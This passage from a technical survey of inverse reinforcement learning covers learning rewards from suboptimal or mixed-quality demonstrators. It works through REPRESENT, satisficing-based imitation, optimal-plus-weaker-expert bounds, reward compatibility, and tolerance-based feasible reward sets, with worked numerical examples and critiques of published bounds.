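where R₀ is a task reward that everyone shares, R̃ᵢ belongs to the style and αᵢ is its weight. This resembles the shared reward and personal biases in IRLEED, but the evidence about quality comes from noise, as in D-REX. For each style, REPRESENT learns a first reward and policy from the demonstrations, adds noise to the policy and fits a smooth curve to the way its estimated performance declines. It then fits the shared and style rewards together so that their sum follows all the curves. One penalty keeps the style rewards small, and another term pushes each of them to score the other styles'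 demonstrations lower.

A method designed for one style can perform much worse when the demonstrations mix several. Xue and colleagues tested SSRR, an earlier noise-based method, on the hopping robot. Its rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.93 and 0.92 when they fitted the two styles separately, but at only 0.58 when they pooled the data. REPRESENT's shared reward reached 0.95. A policy trained on it scored 1,692, compared with 1,393 for the average demonstration and less than 1 for D-REX. On the running robot, D-REX came much closer to REPRESENT, scoring 3,149 to its 3,540, while the demonstrations averaged 1,208.

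The researchers created these styles by training programs to behave differently and ending the training early. They also recorded people using a keyboard to make a simulated robot arm move a kettle, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. The score is the negative of the kettle's distance from its target, summed over time. The two groups of demonstrations scored −123 and −174, and a policy trained on the shared reward scored −106. The policies that kept each style barely improved on the demonstrations.

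REPRESENT needs a style label for each demonstration, and it needs noise to make every style worse. Different styles help it find what the demonstrators have in common, but if they all make the same mistake, the shared reward would probably include that too.

### Behaviour that every demonstrator would accept

The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people facing hard decisions settle for an acceptable result instead of looking for the best one, which he called satisficing. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to demonstrations. A beginner who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily may be content because it didn't crash. The demonstration then shows what the beginner would accept, and the learner aims to produce behavior that every demonstrator would accept.

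The method doesn't infer a reward. It describes each attempt by a list of costs, such as the distance from the landing pad and the speed of rotation, and trains a policy to beat the demonstrations on every cost by a margin. Its measure of failure, called subdominance, is

Σₖ max(0, αₖ(fₖ − f̃ₖ) + 1)

where fₖ is the learner's cost k, f̃ₖ is the demonstrator's, and a larger αₖ means a smaller required margin. Suppose that both α's are 1 and a demonstrator lands 3 metres off target with a rotation cost of 2. A learner with costs of 1 and 1 has a subdominance of zero. If its rotation cost is 2.5 instead, the subdominance is 1.5, however precisely it lands.

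If the subdominance is zero, anyone who judges the whole attempt and never treats a cost as a good thing is guaranteed to accept the learner's behavior, whatever weights they put on the costs. Shah and colleagues do not need to know those weights or the demonstrators' standards, which can change from one attempt to the next. Bad demonstrations also do little harm. Once the learner beats a demonstration on every cost by the margin, that demonstration contributes zero and no longer affects training, however many copies of it there are.

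But the researchers must know which features matter and in which direction. Listing plays of a2 as a cost would solve the two-action example, but only because it gives away the answer. Shah and colleagues also tried learning the costs from judgements of which demonstrations were acceptable. This worked well for some tasks but failed for the spacecraft, where the average score was −269.

In all five simulated tasks, the method's attempts with hand-picked costs beat new demonstrations on every cost more often than a randomly chosen demonstration did. T-REX's attempts almost never beat them on every cost. When balancing a pole on a cart, for example, T-REX kept the pole upright but moved the cart about much more than the demonstrators had. However, a policy that everyone would accept does not necessarily earn the highest return. On the hopping robot, a version of T-REX that used the same costs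 earned a true return of 2,657, compared with 1,470 for the main version of Shah and colleagues' method.

Non-expert players also landed the spacecraft with a game controller, scoring 173 on average. The main version of the method scored 193, while T-REX scored −569 and simple copying scored −75. But the other versions scored between 6 and −487, so the method's success with human players depended heavily on the details of training.

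## One optimal expert and several weaker ones

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting like that of a racing team watching its professional driver, test drivers and juniors on the same track. The observer knows that the professional is an expert whose behaviour is optimal under the true reward, and that each weaker driver i performs at most ξᵢ worse than the expert. This is easier than learning from a group in which everyone is suboptimal, because the expert already shows which actions are best. The weaker drivers add information about how much worse the other actions are.

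### Two ways through a corner

The smallest example has two states. In the first state, a driver chooses between action 1 and action 2, which could be two lines through a corner. Both lead to the second state, where all drivers behave alike. The rewards r₁ and r₂ of the two actions lie between 0 and 1, so each possible pair is a point in a square of area 1. The expert takes action 1, which shows only that r₁ is at least as large as r₂. The pairs that satisfy this condition fill half the square, an area of 0.50.

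Now suppose a junior driver takes action 2 and ξ is 0.2. The two drivers do the same thing afterwards, so the junior loses exactly r₁ − r₂, which can be at most 0.2. This removes a triangle with two sides of length 0.8 and an area of 0.32, leaving an area of 0.18. In general, the remaining area is ξ − ξ²/2, so a looser bound of 0.5 would leave 0.375.

The junior doesn't help rank the two actions, but the size of the difference matters when conditions change. Suppose new tyres would earn an extra 0.3 on the next straight but make action 1 impossible. The team can't tell from the expert alone whether to fit them, because action 1 might be better by 0.6. If it is better by at most 0.2, the tyres are worth fitting.

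### The constraint that each weaker driver adds

In a larger problem, a reward makes the expert optimal exactly when it has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

Here V(s) is the expert's total discounted reward from state s onwards, and s′ is the next state. ζ(s, a) is the loss from taking action a once and then driving like the expert. It is zero for the actions the expert takes and cannot be negative for the others. The two terms with V have the same form as reward shaping. The expert's behaviour therefore does not determine V or the losses for other actions, although the limits on the size of the reward restrict both.

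The assumption about weaker driver i is that from every starting state, this driver's discounted total is within ξᵢ of the expert's. Poiani and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when, for every starting state s₀,

Σₛ nᵢ(s₀, s) Σₐ πᵢ(a | s) ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ

where nᵢ(s₀, s) is the expected discounted number of visits that driver i makes to state s after starting in s₀, and πᵢ(a | s) is the probability that the driver takes action a there. The inner sum covers only the actions that the expert never takes. The left-hand side therefore adds up the losses from all the driver's mistakes, each multiplied by how often the driver makes it. V does not appear in it, so weaker drivers do nothing about the ambiguity from shaping.

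In the earlier two-road example, the direct driver is the expert and leaves the side street at once, while the hesitant driver stays there half the time. With a discount factor of 1/2, the hesitant driver makes 4/3 discounted visits to the side street. Staying for one step loses 1/2 under the true reward, so the total loss ξ is 4/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/3. The suboptimality gap calculated earlier was 1/6 because it includes the factor 1 − γ, which ξ omits. An observer who knows only that ξ is 1/3 can work backwards to conclude that staying loses at most 1/2.

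| Action the direct driver avoids | Largest possible loss, direct driver alone | Largest possible loss, with the hesitant driver |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, stay | 1 | 1/2 |
| Main road, change | 3/2 | 3/2 |

The hesitant driver never leaves the main road, so the limit in the last row doesn't change. A weaker driver who always acted as the expert does would change no limits. Neither would a driver with a very large ξ, since no driver can lose more than 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. How often the driver makes the mistake also matters. If the hesitant driver stayed on the side street only one time in ten and ξ were still 1/3, the constraint would allow a loss of up to 3.2 for staying, so it would exclude nothing. A weaker driver is most informative when they often do something the expert avoids and still do nearly as well.

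Poiani and colleagues also calculated these limits for a forest-management problem with ten states and two actions. Their weaker experts were the policies an algorithm produced before it reached the optimal one. The limits on many losses fell well below the general maximum of 10. However, they calculated each ξ from the true reward, which an observer would not have.

### Where the bound could come from

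An observer may be able to derive ξ from the reason why a driver is weaker. If the driver plans perfectly but with a different discount factor γ′, Poiani and colleagues show that the loss is at most

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

For a true discount factor of 0.9 and a driver who uses 0.8, the bound is 10, which is the most anyone can lose, so it is useless. When the driver's discount factor is lower than the true one, as here, one of the two terms in their proof can't be positive, so the bound can be halved to 5. They also give a bound for drivers who plan perfectly but use slightly wrong transition probabilities. At a discount factor of 0.9, that bound becomes useless once the driver assigns about 3 percentage points of probability to the wrong next states.

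Their third formula is for a driver who behaves much like the expert. If the two drivers' action probabilities differ by at most κ in total in any state, the formula sets ξ to κ/(1 − γ). This is too small. Suppose staying in the race earns 1 per step, and a junior copies the expert except for a 1% chance of making a race-ending mistake at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert collects 10 and the junior about 9.17, a loss of 0.83. The probabilities differ by 0.02 in total, so the formula gives 0.2, and an observer who used it would exclude the true reward. The proof leaves out the possibility that a different action also leads to a different next state. A bound of κ/(2(1 − γ)²) holds, and equals 1 in this example.

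### The cost of estimating the set

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows the track and every driver's policy exactly. Poiani and colleagues also study what happens when the observer has to estimate them from queries. In each query, the observer picks a state and an action, and receives a random next state and one action from each driver in the chosen state. The observer could use a racing simulator for this, but not a collection of recorded laps. With probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the estimated set has to be within a distance α of some reward in the true set, and vice versa.

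With S states and A actions, they prove that any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of queries at least proportional to

SA (S + log(1/δ)) / (α²(1 − γ)²)

This much is already necessary to estimate the expert's set alone. Weaker drivers can make the set smaller, but they don't make it cheaper to estimate. They can even make it more expensive. Let π_min be the smallest positive probability with which any weaker driver takes any action, and let q be the largest ξ divided by π_min. For problems with q below 1, the number of queries must also be at least proportional to

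q² S log(1/δ) / (α² π_min)

This is because the limit on an action's loss depends on how often the driver takes it, and measuring the frequency of a rare action takes many observations.

The algorithm they analyse queries every state-action pair equally often, estimates all the probabilities from the observed frequencies, and returns the set of rewards that these estimates imply. If q is at most 1, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The hesitant driver meets this condition, with q equal to 2/3. For larger q, the number of queries in their guarantee grows with the square of q until q reaches 1/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.9, it can be up to 100 times as large as at q = 1. Nobody has shown whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

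### Too many states

Even an optimal algorithm can need about a hundred times as many queries when there are ten times as many states. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, object that this growth rules out applications such as driving, where the number of states is enormous or infinite. Ordinary reinforcement learning often handles large state spaces by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a few known features, so that the learner only has to estimate a few weights. *Reward Compatibility* proves that this assumption is not enough to learn the feasible set efficiently.

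Their proof uses a one-step problem that starts in one of S states at random. Action a1 earns the same unknown amount θ, between −1 and 1, in every state, and action a2 always earns 0. An expert who takes a1 in every state is optimal for any θ from 0 to 1, so the feasible set is that whole interval. But if the expert takes a2 in just one state and a1 in the rest, the two actions must be equally good, and the feasible set shrinks to θ = 0. An observer can't rule out this second case without seeing the expert act in every state, which takes at least S observations.

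Lazzati and colleagues extend the proof to suboptimal demonstrators, but the result matters much less in that case. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states and the demonstrator has a tolerance of 0.1. If the demonstrator always takes a1, θ can be anything from −0.1 to 1. If the demonstrator takes a1 in all but one state, θ can be anything from −0.1001 to 1. An algorithm would still have to check every state to tell these two ranges apart, but few applications need that much accuracy.

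This holds whenever there is only an upper bound on the gap. Shrinking a reward shrinks every suboptimality gap in proportion, so a reward whose gap is slightly above a positive tolerance is always close to one whose gap is within it. If the gap is 0.101 and the tolerance is 0.1, shrinking the reward by 1% is enough. With a tolerance of zero, shrinking the reward doesn't help unless it makes the reward constant. The objection therefore applies fully to the racing-driver problem, which assumes that one driver is exactly optimal.

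### Grading rewards instead of sorting them

Lazzati and colleagues propose measuring how badly each reward fits, rather than only checking whether it belongs to the feasible set. When the demonstrator is an expert, the measure is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap under the candidate reward. They call it non-compatibility, since a larger number means a worse fit. In their example, an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup chooses the muffin.

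| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The feasible set excludes all three rewards because none of them makes the muffin the best choice. Yet A explains the choice almost perfectly, while C doesn't explain it at all. A and B get the same grade although they rank cake and soup in opposite orders. This is reasonable because the expert's choice provides no information about how cake and soup compare.

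The grade is also much easier to estimate than the set. In the one-step problem with S equally likely states, an exception in one state changes the non-compatibility of any θ by at most 1/S. About 740 randomly sampled choices are enough to estimate the non-compatibility of θ = 1 to within 0.05 with 95% probability, whether there are a thousand states or a billion.

For longer problems, Lazzati and colleagues describe an algorithm called CATY-IRL:

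1. Explore the environment, without any particular reward in mind, to learn where actions lead.
2. Take a candidate reward and average its total over the demonstrator's recorded trips.
3. Use the exploration data to estimate the best total that anyone could achieve under that reward.
4. Subtract the demonstrator's average from this best total, and accept the reward if the difference is below a chosen threshold.

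Under the linear assumption, the amount of data needed depends on the number of features and the length of a trip, but not on the number of states. The algorithm is also practical because it tests one reward at a time instead of trying to list a feasible set, which contains infinitely many rewards. The evidence for it is theoretical so far, as the paper reports no experiments.

The threshold makes the test less strict. With a threshold of 0.01, the test accepts both A and B, and a program that maximised B would choose the soup. If the expert values muffin and cake at 1 and soup at 0, this is the worst choice. The exact feasible set allows such mistakes too, because it includes rewards under which the expert's action ties with a bad one. An accepted reward is a reasonable explanation of the behaviour, but it isn't necessarily safe to maximise.

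Step 1 also requires the freedom to explore. Suppose the only data are recorded laps in which every driver turns left at a junction, and a candidate reward gives 1 for reaching a certain place. If turning right leads to that place, the drivers' gap is 1, and if it leads to the same place as turning left, the gap is 0. More recordings of left turns can't show where turning right leads. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest non-compatibility consistent with the recordings, here 0 and 1. Even a weak driver who turned right once would narrow this range by showing where the turn leads.

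### Drivers who lose at least a certain amount

A constant reward satisfies every upper bound on a driver's loss, because no driver loses anything under it. Kim and colleagues, who drop the optimal expert, face the same problem. Tighter upper bounds do not help. In the two-action corner example, lowering ξ from 0.2 towards 0 moves the feasible set closer to r₁ = r₂, and at ξ = 0 the only feasible rewards are those with r₁ = r₂.

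Lazzati and colleagues therefore also allow a lower bound, so a demonstrator's gap must lie between L and U. If the junior driver loses between 0.1 and 0.2, r₁ − r₂ lies in that range. This reduces the area of possible reward pairs from 0.18 to 0.085 and excludes the constant reward. Non-compatibility is now the distance from the gap to the interval [L, U]. A constant reward has a gap of zero, so its non-compatibility is L. Lazzati and colleagues suggest raising the acceptance threshold if L and U are uncertain, but a threshold of L or more would accept the constant reward again.

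A lower bound on a demonstrator's loss is informative even without an expert. If a driver has two actions and takes action 2, and the observer knows that this loses at least 0.1, then action 1 must be better by at least 0.1. With three actions, the observer could conclude only that at least one of the other two is better.

Poiani and colleagues also consider lower bounds, but they require the driver to lose at least ξ from every starting state. No reward satisfies this in the corner example, because the junior drives exactly like the expert in the second state. Lazzati and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the loss only from where the trip begins. Lower bounds are most informative for drivers who are much worse than the expert, while upper bounds are most informative for drivers who are nearly as good.

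An observer who knows the exact loss from every state can learn even more from the weaker drivers. Suppose no driver acts at random and each action the expert avoids is taken by some weaker driver. Poiani and colleagues show that each loss ζ(s, a) must then equal (1 − γ)ξ for the driver who takes that action, which leaves only the ambiguity from shaping.

But knowing that someone loses at least 0.1 requires a scale for the reward. A reward with r₁ − r₂ = 0.15 satisfies the junior's two bounds. Halving it leads to the same behaviour, but the halved reward no longer satisfies both bounds. If the reward is a time in seconds, the team can measure the loss with a stopwatch. If it also includes tyre wear and risk, someone has to decide how many seconds those are worth, which is part of what the team wanted to learn from its drivers. Lazzati and colleagues mention using the demonstrator's share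 of the best achievable return instead. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't affect this share, but adding a constant does. A driver who earns 0.4 when the best possible return is 0.5 reaches 80% of it, and adding 0.5 to every return raises this to 90%.

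## No optimal expert: combining a tolerance for each demonstrator

The racing team had one optimal driver to rely on. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a method for groups with no optimal demonstrator. An observer declares a tolerance for each demonstrator, and the method keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of optimal by no more than their tolerance.

### The definition

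Let d₁ to d_K be the occupancies of K demonstrators and ε₁ to ε_K their tolerances. Writing gap(r, d) for the suboptimality gap of occupancy d under reward r, the feasible reward set is

R(D) = {r : gap(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k}

where D is the list of occupancies and tolerances. Rewards must be non-negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but the constant reward remains.

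Because rewards must sum to one, the meaning of a tolerance depends on how widely the reward is spread. If a reward is spread evenly over n state-action pairs, no policy can earn more than 1/n, so no demonstrator can fall short of the best return by more than that. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore excludes no reward that is spread evenly over ten or more pairs. Someone who believes that a demonstrator earns at least 90% of the best return can't just declare a tolerance of 0.1, because for a reward spread evenly over 50 pairs, the tolerance should be at most 0.002.

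Kim and colleagues' gap is also an average over starting states, so a demonstrator who does badly from a starting point that comes up once in a hundred trips can still have a small tolerance. In the racing problem, by contrast, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) limits a weaker driver's loss from every state separately.

### One value function for everyone

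To check a reward against this definition, one needs the best achievable return under it. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to every state, far too many to compare. Kim and colleagues avoid the comparison by introducing an unknown number v(s) for each state and requiring

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every state s and action a

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k

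where s′ is the next state and s₀ the starting state.

The first line requires v(s) to be at least the reward of any action plus the discounted v of the next state. Applying this inequality to each later state in turn shows that v(s) is at least the discounted total of any policy that starts in s. The first term of the second line is therefore at least the best achievable return, and the left-hand side is at least the demonstrator's gap. So if the second line holds, the gap is within the tolerance. Conversely, the smallest v that satisfies the first line equals the best achievable total in every state. The left-hand side then equals the gap, so this v also satisfies the second line whenever the gap is within the tolerance. A reward is therefore feasible exactly when some v satisfies both lines.

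In the two-road example with γ = 1/2 and a reward of 1 for staying on the main road, staying there requires v(main) ≥ 1 + v(main)/2, so v(main) is at least 2. Changing from the side street to the main road requires v(side) ≥ v(main)/2, so v(side) is at least 1. Every trip starts on the side street, so the first term of the second line is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, which is the direct driver's return. The hesitant driver earns 1/3, so this reward is feasible if the hesitant driver's tolerance is at least 1/6.

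The same v works for every demonstrator because the best achievable return depends on the reward and the roads, not on who is driving. A separate v for each demonstrator would define the same set with more unknowns. Even drivers with different starting points could share one v, because a single v has the lowest possible value in every state at once. Only a driver recorded on a different road network, for example during roadworks, would need a different v.

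The observer already knows or has estimated the occupancies, so no constraint multiplies two unknowns together. The constraints are therefore linear, and standard linear programming can search the whole set. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, there are 11,000 unknowns and 10,000 constraints of the first kind, plus one constraint for each demonstrator.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had used a similar linear program for a single expert in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*. They gave it some slack because the expert might be only nearly optimal and because the recordings give only an estimate of the expert's occupancy. The estimation problem also applies to a group of demonstrators. A recording that stops after H steps misses a share γᴴ of the discounted time, which is 13% for 40 steps at a discount factor of 0.95. Since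 rewards are never negative, the missing steps can only lower a demonstrator's measured return. A tolerance that is exactly right for the full behaviour may therefore be too tight for the recording and exclude the true reward.

### Why declared slack differs from fitted slack

Allowing a demonstrator to fall short is an older idea. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) used it in *Maximum Margin Planning*, a method for teaching mobile robots to plan routes from example paths. The method looks for a reward under which each example scores higher than every alternative by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from the example. A slack variable measures how far each example falls short of the required margin, and the method minimises the total slack together with a penalty on large weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a recent textbook, explains that an imperfect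 expert can make a related method return a reward of zero everywhere, and that with slack added the method can still return an informative reward.

The constraints look much like those of Kim and colleagues, including a v for each state. In maximum margin planning, however, each example can come from a different map, so each has its own v. More importantly, maximum margin planning sets the slack while it fits the reward, and every unit of slack adds to the total it minimises.

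As a result, the majority can still win. In the two-action problem, the careful demonstrator plays the better action, a1, 90% of the time and a careless one always plays a2. Suppose each of them makes ten choices, giving 9 plays of a1 and 11 of a2. Write Δ for the reward of a1 minus that of a2, as before, and require a margin of 1. Each play of a1 then needs a slack of 1 − Δ and each play of a2 a slack of 1 + Δ, as long as Δ lies between −1 and 1. The total is

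9(1 − Δ) + 11(1 + Δ) = 20 + 2Δ

which is lowest at Δ = −1, the wrong answer. (This assumes that the penalty on large weights is small and that the cost of slack is proportional to its size.) With a declared tolerance, on the other hand, a demonstrator's loss costs nothing until it reaches the limit.

### The two-action data again

Suppose the careful demonstrator has a tolerance of 0.1 and each careless one has a tolerance of 1. If Δ is positive, the careful demonstrator loses 0.1Δ by playing a2 10% of the time, and this loss never exceeds 0.1. If Δ is negative, a2 is the best action, and the careful demonstrator loses 0.9 times the size of Δ by playing a1 90% of the time. That loss is within the tolerance only if Δ is at least −0.1/0.9, or about −0.111.

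The careless demonstrators do not rule out any reward, because no gap can exceed 1. The feasible values of Δ run from −0.111 to 1 for any number of careless demonstrators, including zero. With β = 1 for everyone, the maximum-likelihood estimate of Δ was already −1 with three careless demonstrators.

The set contains both positive and negative values of Δ, so it does not determine which action is better. But always playing a1 loses at most 0.111 under any feasible reward, while always playing a2 could lose 1.

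This robustness depends entirely on the declarations. In the next table, the true value of Δ is 1.

| Tolerance, careful | Tolerance, careless | Feasible values of Δ | Is the true value among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.111 to 1 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.333 to 1 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 1 | −0.056 to 0.5 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.111 to 0.2 | No |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.111 to 0 | No |

The tolerance method can handle any number of bad demonstrators, provided the observer does not understate their tolerances. Overstating a tolerance only makes the set of possible rewards larger, but understating one can exclude the true reward. If the observer wrongly declares one careless demonstrator optimal, the method removes every reward that favours a1, and adding careful demonstrators cannot restore them. One bad demonstrator among a thousand good ones would hardly affect a likelihood method, though many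 bad ones could mislead it.

The method also gives no warning of the mistake. The constant reward satisfies every tolerance, so the feasible set is never empty, even when the declarations are contradictory. The interval in the last row of the table looks ordinary.

A lower limit on a demonstrator's loss would exclude the constant reward, but it would also make the set of feasible rewards harder to search. If we know that the careful demonstrator loses between 0.05 and 0.1, then Δ lies either between 0.5 and 1 or between −0.111 and −0.056. Lazzati and colleagues, whose definition allows both upper and lower limits, find the same kind of split in one of their proofs. A linear program can't search both pieces at once, because the average of two feasible rewards may fall in the gap between them. With only upper limits, any average of feasible rewards is also feasible.

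### When another demonstrator adds information

Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the feasible set can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks exactly when the new tolerance is smaller than the demonstrator's largest gap across the rewards already in the set, because the new condition removes every reward that gives a gap above the tolerance.

In the two-action problem, adding any number of demonstrators just like the careful one leaves the feasible set unchanged, because each has a gap of at most 0.1 under every reward already in the set. Adding a better demonstrator, who plays a1 99% of the time and has a tolerance of 0.01, narrows the set by raising the lower end of the interval from −0.111 to −0.010.

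Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check, because it doesn't involve a search through the set. Count the state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators have visited, and call the number n. Let α be the share of time that the newcomer spends on pairs nobody has visited before. The set is certain to shrink if

α/n > ε

where ε is the newcomer's tolerance. To prove this, they construct a reward of 1/n on each visited pair and zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator earns 1/n under it, which is the most anyone can earn, so all their gaps are zero and the reward is feasible. The newcomer earns less by α/n. If that exceeds the tolerance, the newcomer's condition removes this reward.

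The test is strict: if earlier demonstrators have visited 50 pairs and the newcomer spends 20% of the time on new ones, the tolerance has to be below 0.004. The test can also miss useful demonstrators. In the two-action problem, the better demonstrator visits nothing new, because the careful one has already played both actions, but still shrinks the set.

The method is meant to recover the target set, which contains every reward under which the truly optimal policy is optimal. For these results, Kim and colleagues assume that the tolerances exclude none of these rewards. A tolerance can correctly limit a demonstrator's actual loss and still violate this assumption. Suppose a1 is better by only 0.3 (Δ = 0.3), so that a careless demonstrator loses 0.3 and a tolerance of 0.3 is correct. Always playing a1 would also be optimal if Δ were 1, and the careless demonstrator would then lose 1, so the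 assumption requires a tolerance of 1.

In the racing problem, watching the junior driver helped because the junior's bound of 0.2 removed many rewards under which the expert was optimal. Kim and colleagues instead aim only to narrow the rewards down to a target set, the one an optimal expert would have given them. An observer who knows the smaller, true tolerances can still use them to get a smaller set that contains the true reward, but that set may no longer contain the whole target set.

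### A bound from demonstrators who are nearly optimal

Kim and colleagues use the largest loss that the truly optimal policy has under any feasible reward to measure how far the feasible set can extend beyond the target set. If this loss is zero, every feasible reward makes the truly optimal policy optimal. They also show that the distance from any feasible reward to the target set is at most this loss times a constant that depends only on the environment. In the two-action problem, the largest loss is 0.111, and the feasible reward farthest from the target set gives 0.444 to a1 and 0.556 to a2. The closest reward in the target set gives 0.5 to each, so the two rewards differ by 0.056 on each action, which is half of the largest loss.

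Their first recovery theorem bounds the loss by how close the demonstrators are to optimal behaviour. Let d* be the optimal occupancy and choose any weighted average d of the demonstrators' occupancies, with ε as the same average of their tolerances. Then

largest loss ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two occupancies over all state-action pairs. The proof has two steps. A policy's gap is the best return minus its own return, and its own return is linear in its occupancy. The average d therefore has a gap equal to the average of the demonstrators' gaps, which is at most ε under any feasible reward. Replacing d by d* then changes the return by at most ‖d − d*‖₁, since no reward is larger than 1.

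The second step is looser than it needs to be. Both occupancies sum to one, so if d* has a smaller share than d in some places, it must have an equally larger share in others, and only half of the total difference can contribute to the bound. The bound still holds with ‖d − d*‖₁ divided by two. For the careful demonstrator, the differences are 0.1 for each action, so the theorem gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and the sharper version gives 0.2, while the exact value is 0.111.

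The proof doesn't require the tolerances to be true. In the last row of the table above, the observer wrongly declares a careless demonstrator optimal. The bound still holds, even though every reward in the set makes a1 no better than a2. So a small bound is not evidence that the set contains the true reward.

The theorem's bound is weak when every demonstrator is far from optimal. Averaging the demonstrators rarely helps, because mistakes in different places don't cancel. In a one-step problem with one best action in each state, the distance from the optimal occupancy d* is twice the share of wrong choices, and averaging the demonstrators also averages their shares. If twenty drivers each know one of twenty equally common shortcuts, each is wrong 95% of the time, and so is any average of them. Their distance from d* is 1.9, which makes the bound useless because no loss can exceed 1.

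### A bound from coverage

The second recovery theorem is meant for such groups, and it doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. Choose an accuracy δ. For every reward r̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, there must be a demonstrator k and a reward r′ in the target set such that

(r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0

εₖ − δ ≤ gap(r′, dₖ) ≤ εₖ

If this holds, the truly optimal policy loses at most δ under every feasible reward.

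The product r·(d* − dₖ) is the gap between the optimal policy's return and demonstrator k's return under reward r. The first condition requires this gap to be larger under the bad reward r̃ than under the good reward r′. The second requires the gap under r′ to be at most δ below the demonstrator's tolerance.

The proof splits demonstrator k's gap under r̃ into the optimal policy's loss and that policy's lead over the demonstrator. The loss is more than δ. The lead is greater than it is under r′, where it equals the demonstrator's gap because the policy is optimal under r′. That gap is at least εₖ − δ, so the loss and lead under r̃ sum to more than εₖ, and demonstrator k's tolerance excludes r̃.

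A city with two shortcuts shows how coverage can help and how it can fail. Each shortcut is relevant on half of all trips, and turning into it earns 1/2. Driver A turns into the first and drives past the second, while driver B does the reverse. Together they demonstrate every right choice. The best return is 1/2 and each driver earns 1/4, so a tolerance of 1/4 is correct for both.

Now consider a reward of 3/4 for driving past the first shortcut and 1/4 for turning into the second. The best return is again 1/2, but driver A does neither and earns nothing. A's gap of 1/2 exceeds the tolerance, so the set excludes this reward. However, a reward of 1/2 for driving past each shortcut stays in the set, because it gives both drivers a gap of 1/4, exactly as the true reward does. Under this reward, the policy that is optimal for the true reward earns nothing and falls 1/2 short of the best return,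 the largest shortfall it can have under any reward in this problem.

The larger tolerances that the theory assumes make this worse. Each driver could lose as much as 1/2 under some reward in the target set, so each tolerance has to be at least 1/2. But neither driver can lose more than 1/2 under any reward, so tolerances this large exclude no rewards. The theorem therefore requires more than coverage in the everyday sense, where someone demonstrates each right choice.

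### Can the recovery be exact?

A short calculation, independent of the proofs by Kim and colleagues, shows that exact recovery is impossible in nearly every problem when all the tolerances are positive. They nevertheless conclude that their framework provides conditions for exact recovery under sufficient coverage.

Take a state-action pair z that the optimal policy never uses, and let m be the largest share of time that any policy can spend on it. Mix the constant reward with a reward of 1 on z alone, giving weight 1 − λ to the first and λ to the second. The result is non-negative and sums to one. Every policy earns the same from the constant part, so a policy that spends a share d(z) of its time on z has a gap of

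λ(m − d(z))

No demonstrator's gap can exceed λm, so the mixture is feasible whatever the demonstrators do if λm is at most the smallest tolerance. The optimal policy never uses z, so it loses the full λm. With the largest λ allowed by this argument, that loss is the smaller of m and the smallest tolerance. Both are positive, so the feasible set contains a reward outside the target set unless the optimal policy uses every reachable state-action pair.

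The loss can be larger if the demonstrators spend time on z, because their gaps are then smaller. In the two-action problem, z is a2 and m is 1. The careful demonstrator plays a2 a tenth of the time, so the gap is 0.9λ. This stays within 0.1 for any λ up to 0.111, the same end of the interval as before. If the only data come from the hesitant driver, with a tolerance of 1/6, we can take z to be staying on the side street. A driver could stay there forever, so m is again 1. The hesitant driver spends a third of the time there, so the gap is 2λ/3 and λ can be as large as 1/4. The direct driver, who is truly optimal, then loses 1/4.

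This agrees with the coverage theorem. Let r̃ be the reward of 1 on z alone, under which the optimal policy loses m. Under r̃, the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is −dₖ(z), which is never positive. Under any r′ in the target set, its lead is never negative. The first condition therefore fails for every demonstrator, and the theorem can apply only if δ is at least m, so that r̃ is not among the rewards that must be excluded. Kim and colleagues' proof would also work if the first condition allowed the two leads to be equal. A demonstrator who never uses z could then satisfy it with the constant reward as r′, but only if that demonstrator's tolerance is at most δ. Under either version of the condition, δ can't be zero if every tolerance is positive and such a z exists.

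A tolerance of zero would avoid the obstacle, but it would be accurate only for an optimal demonstrator, and the method was designed for groups without one.

The same argument applies well beyond a single pair. Mixing any reward with the constant reward, in proportions λ and 1 − λ, multiplies every gap by λ and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Since no gap exceeds 1, setting λ to the smallest tolerance makes the mixture feasible. Positive tolerances therefore limit only the size of the differences between policies and never rule out a ranking.

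A small loss on this scale can still mean a complete change of behaviour. Suppose a problem has 1,000 state-action pairs, every tolerance is 0.1, λ is 0.1, and a policy can spend all its time on z. The best policy under the mixture does only z and earns 0.1009, while the truly optimal policy earns 0.0009. The truly optimal policy's loss is only 0.1, but a program that maximised the mixture would abandon the task entirely.

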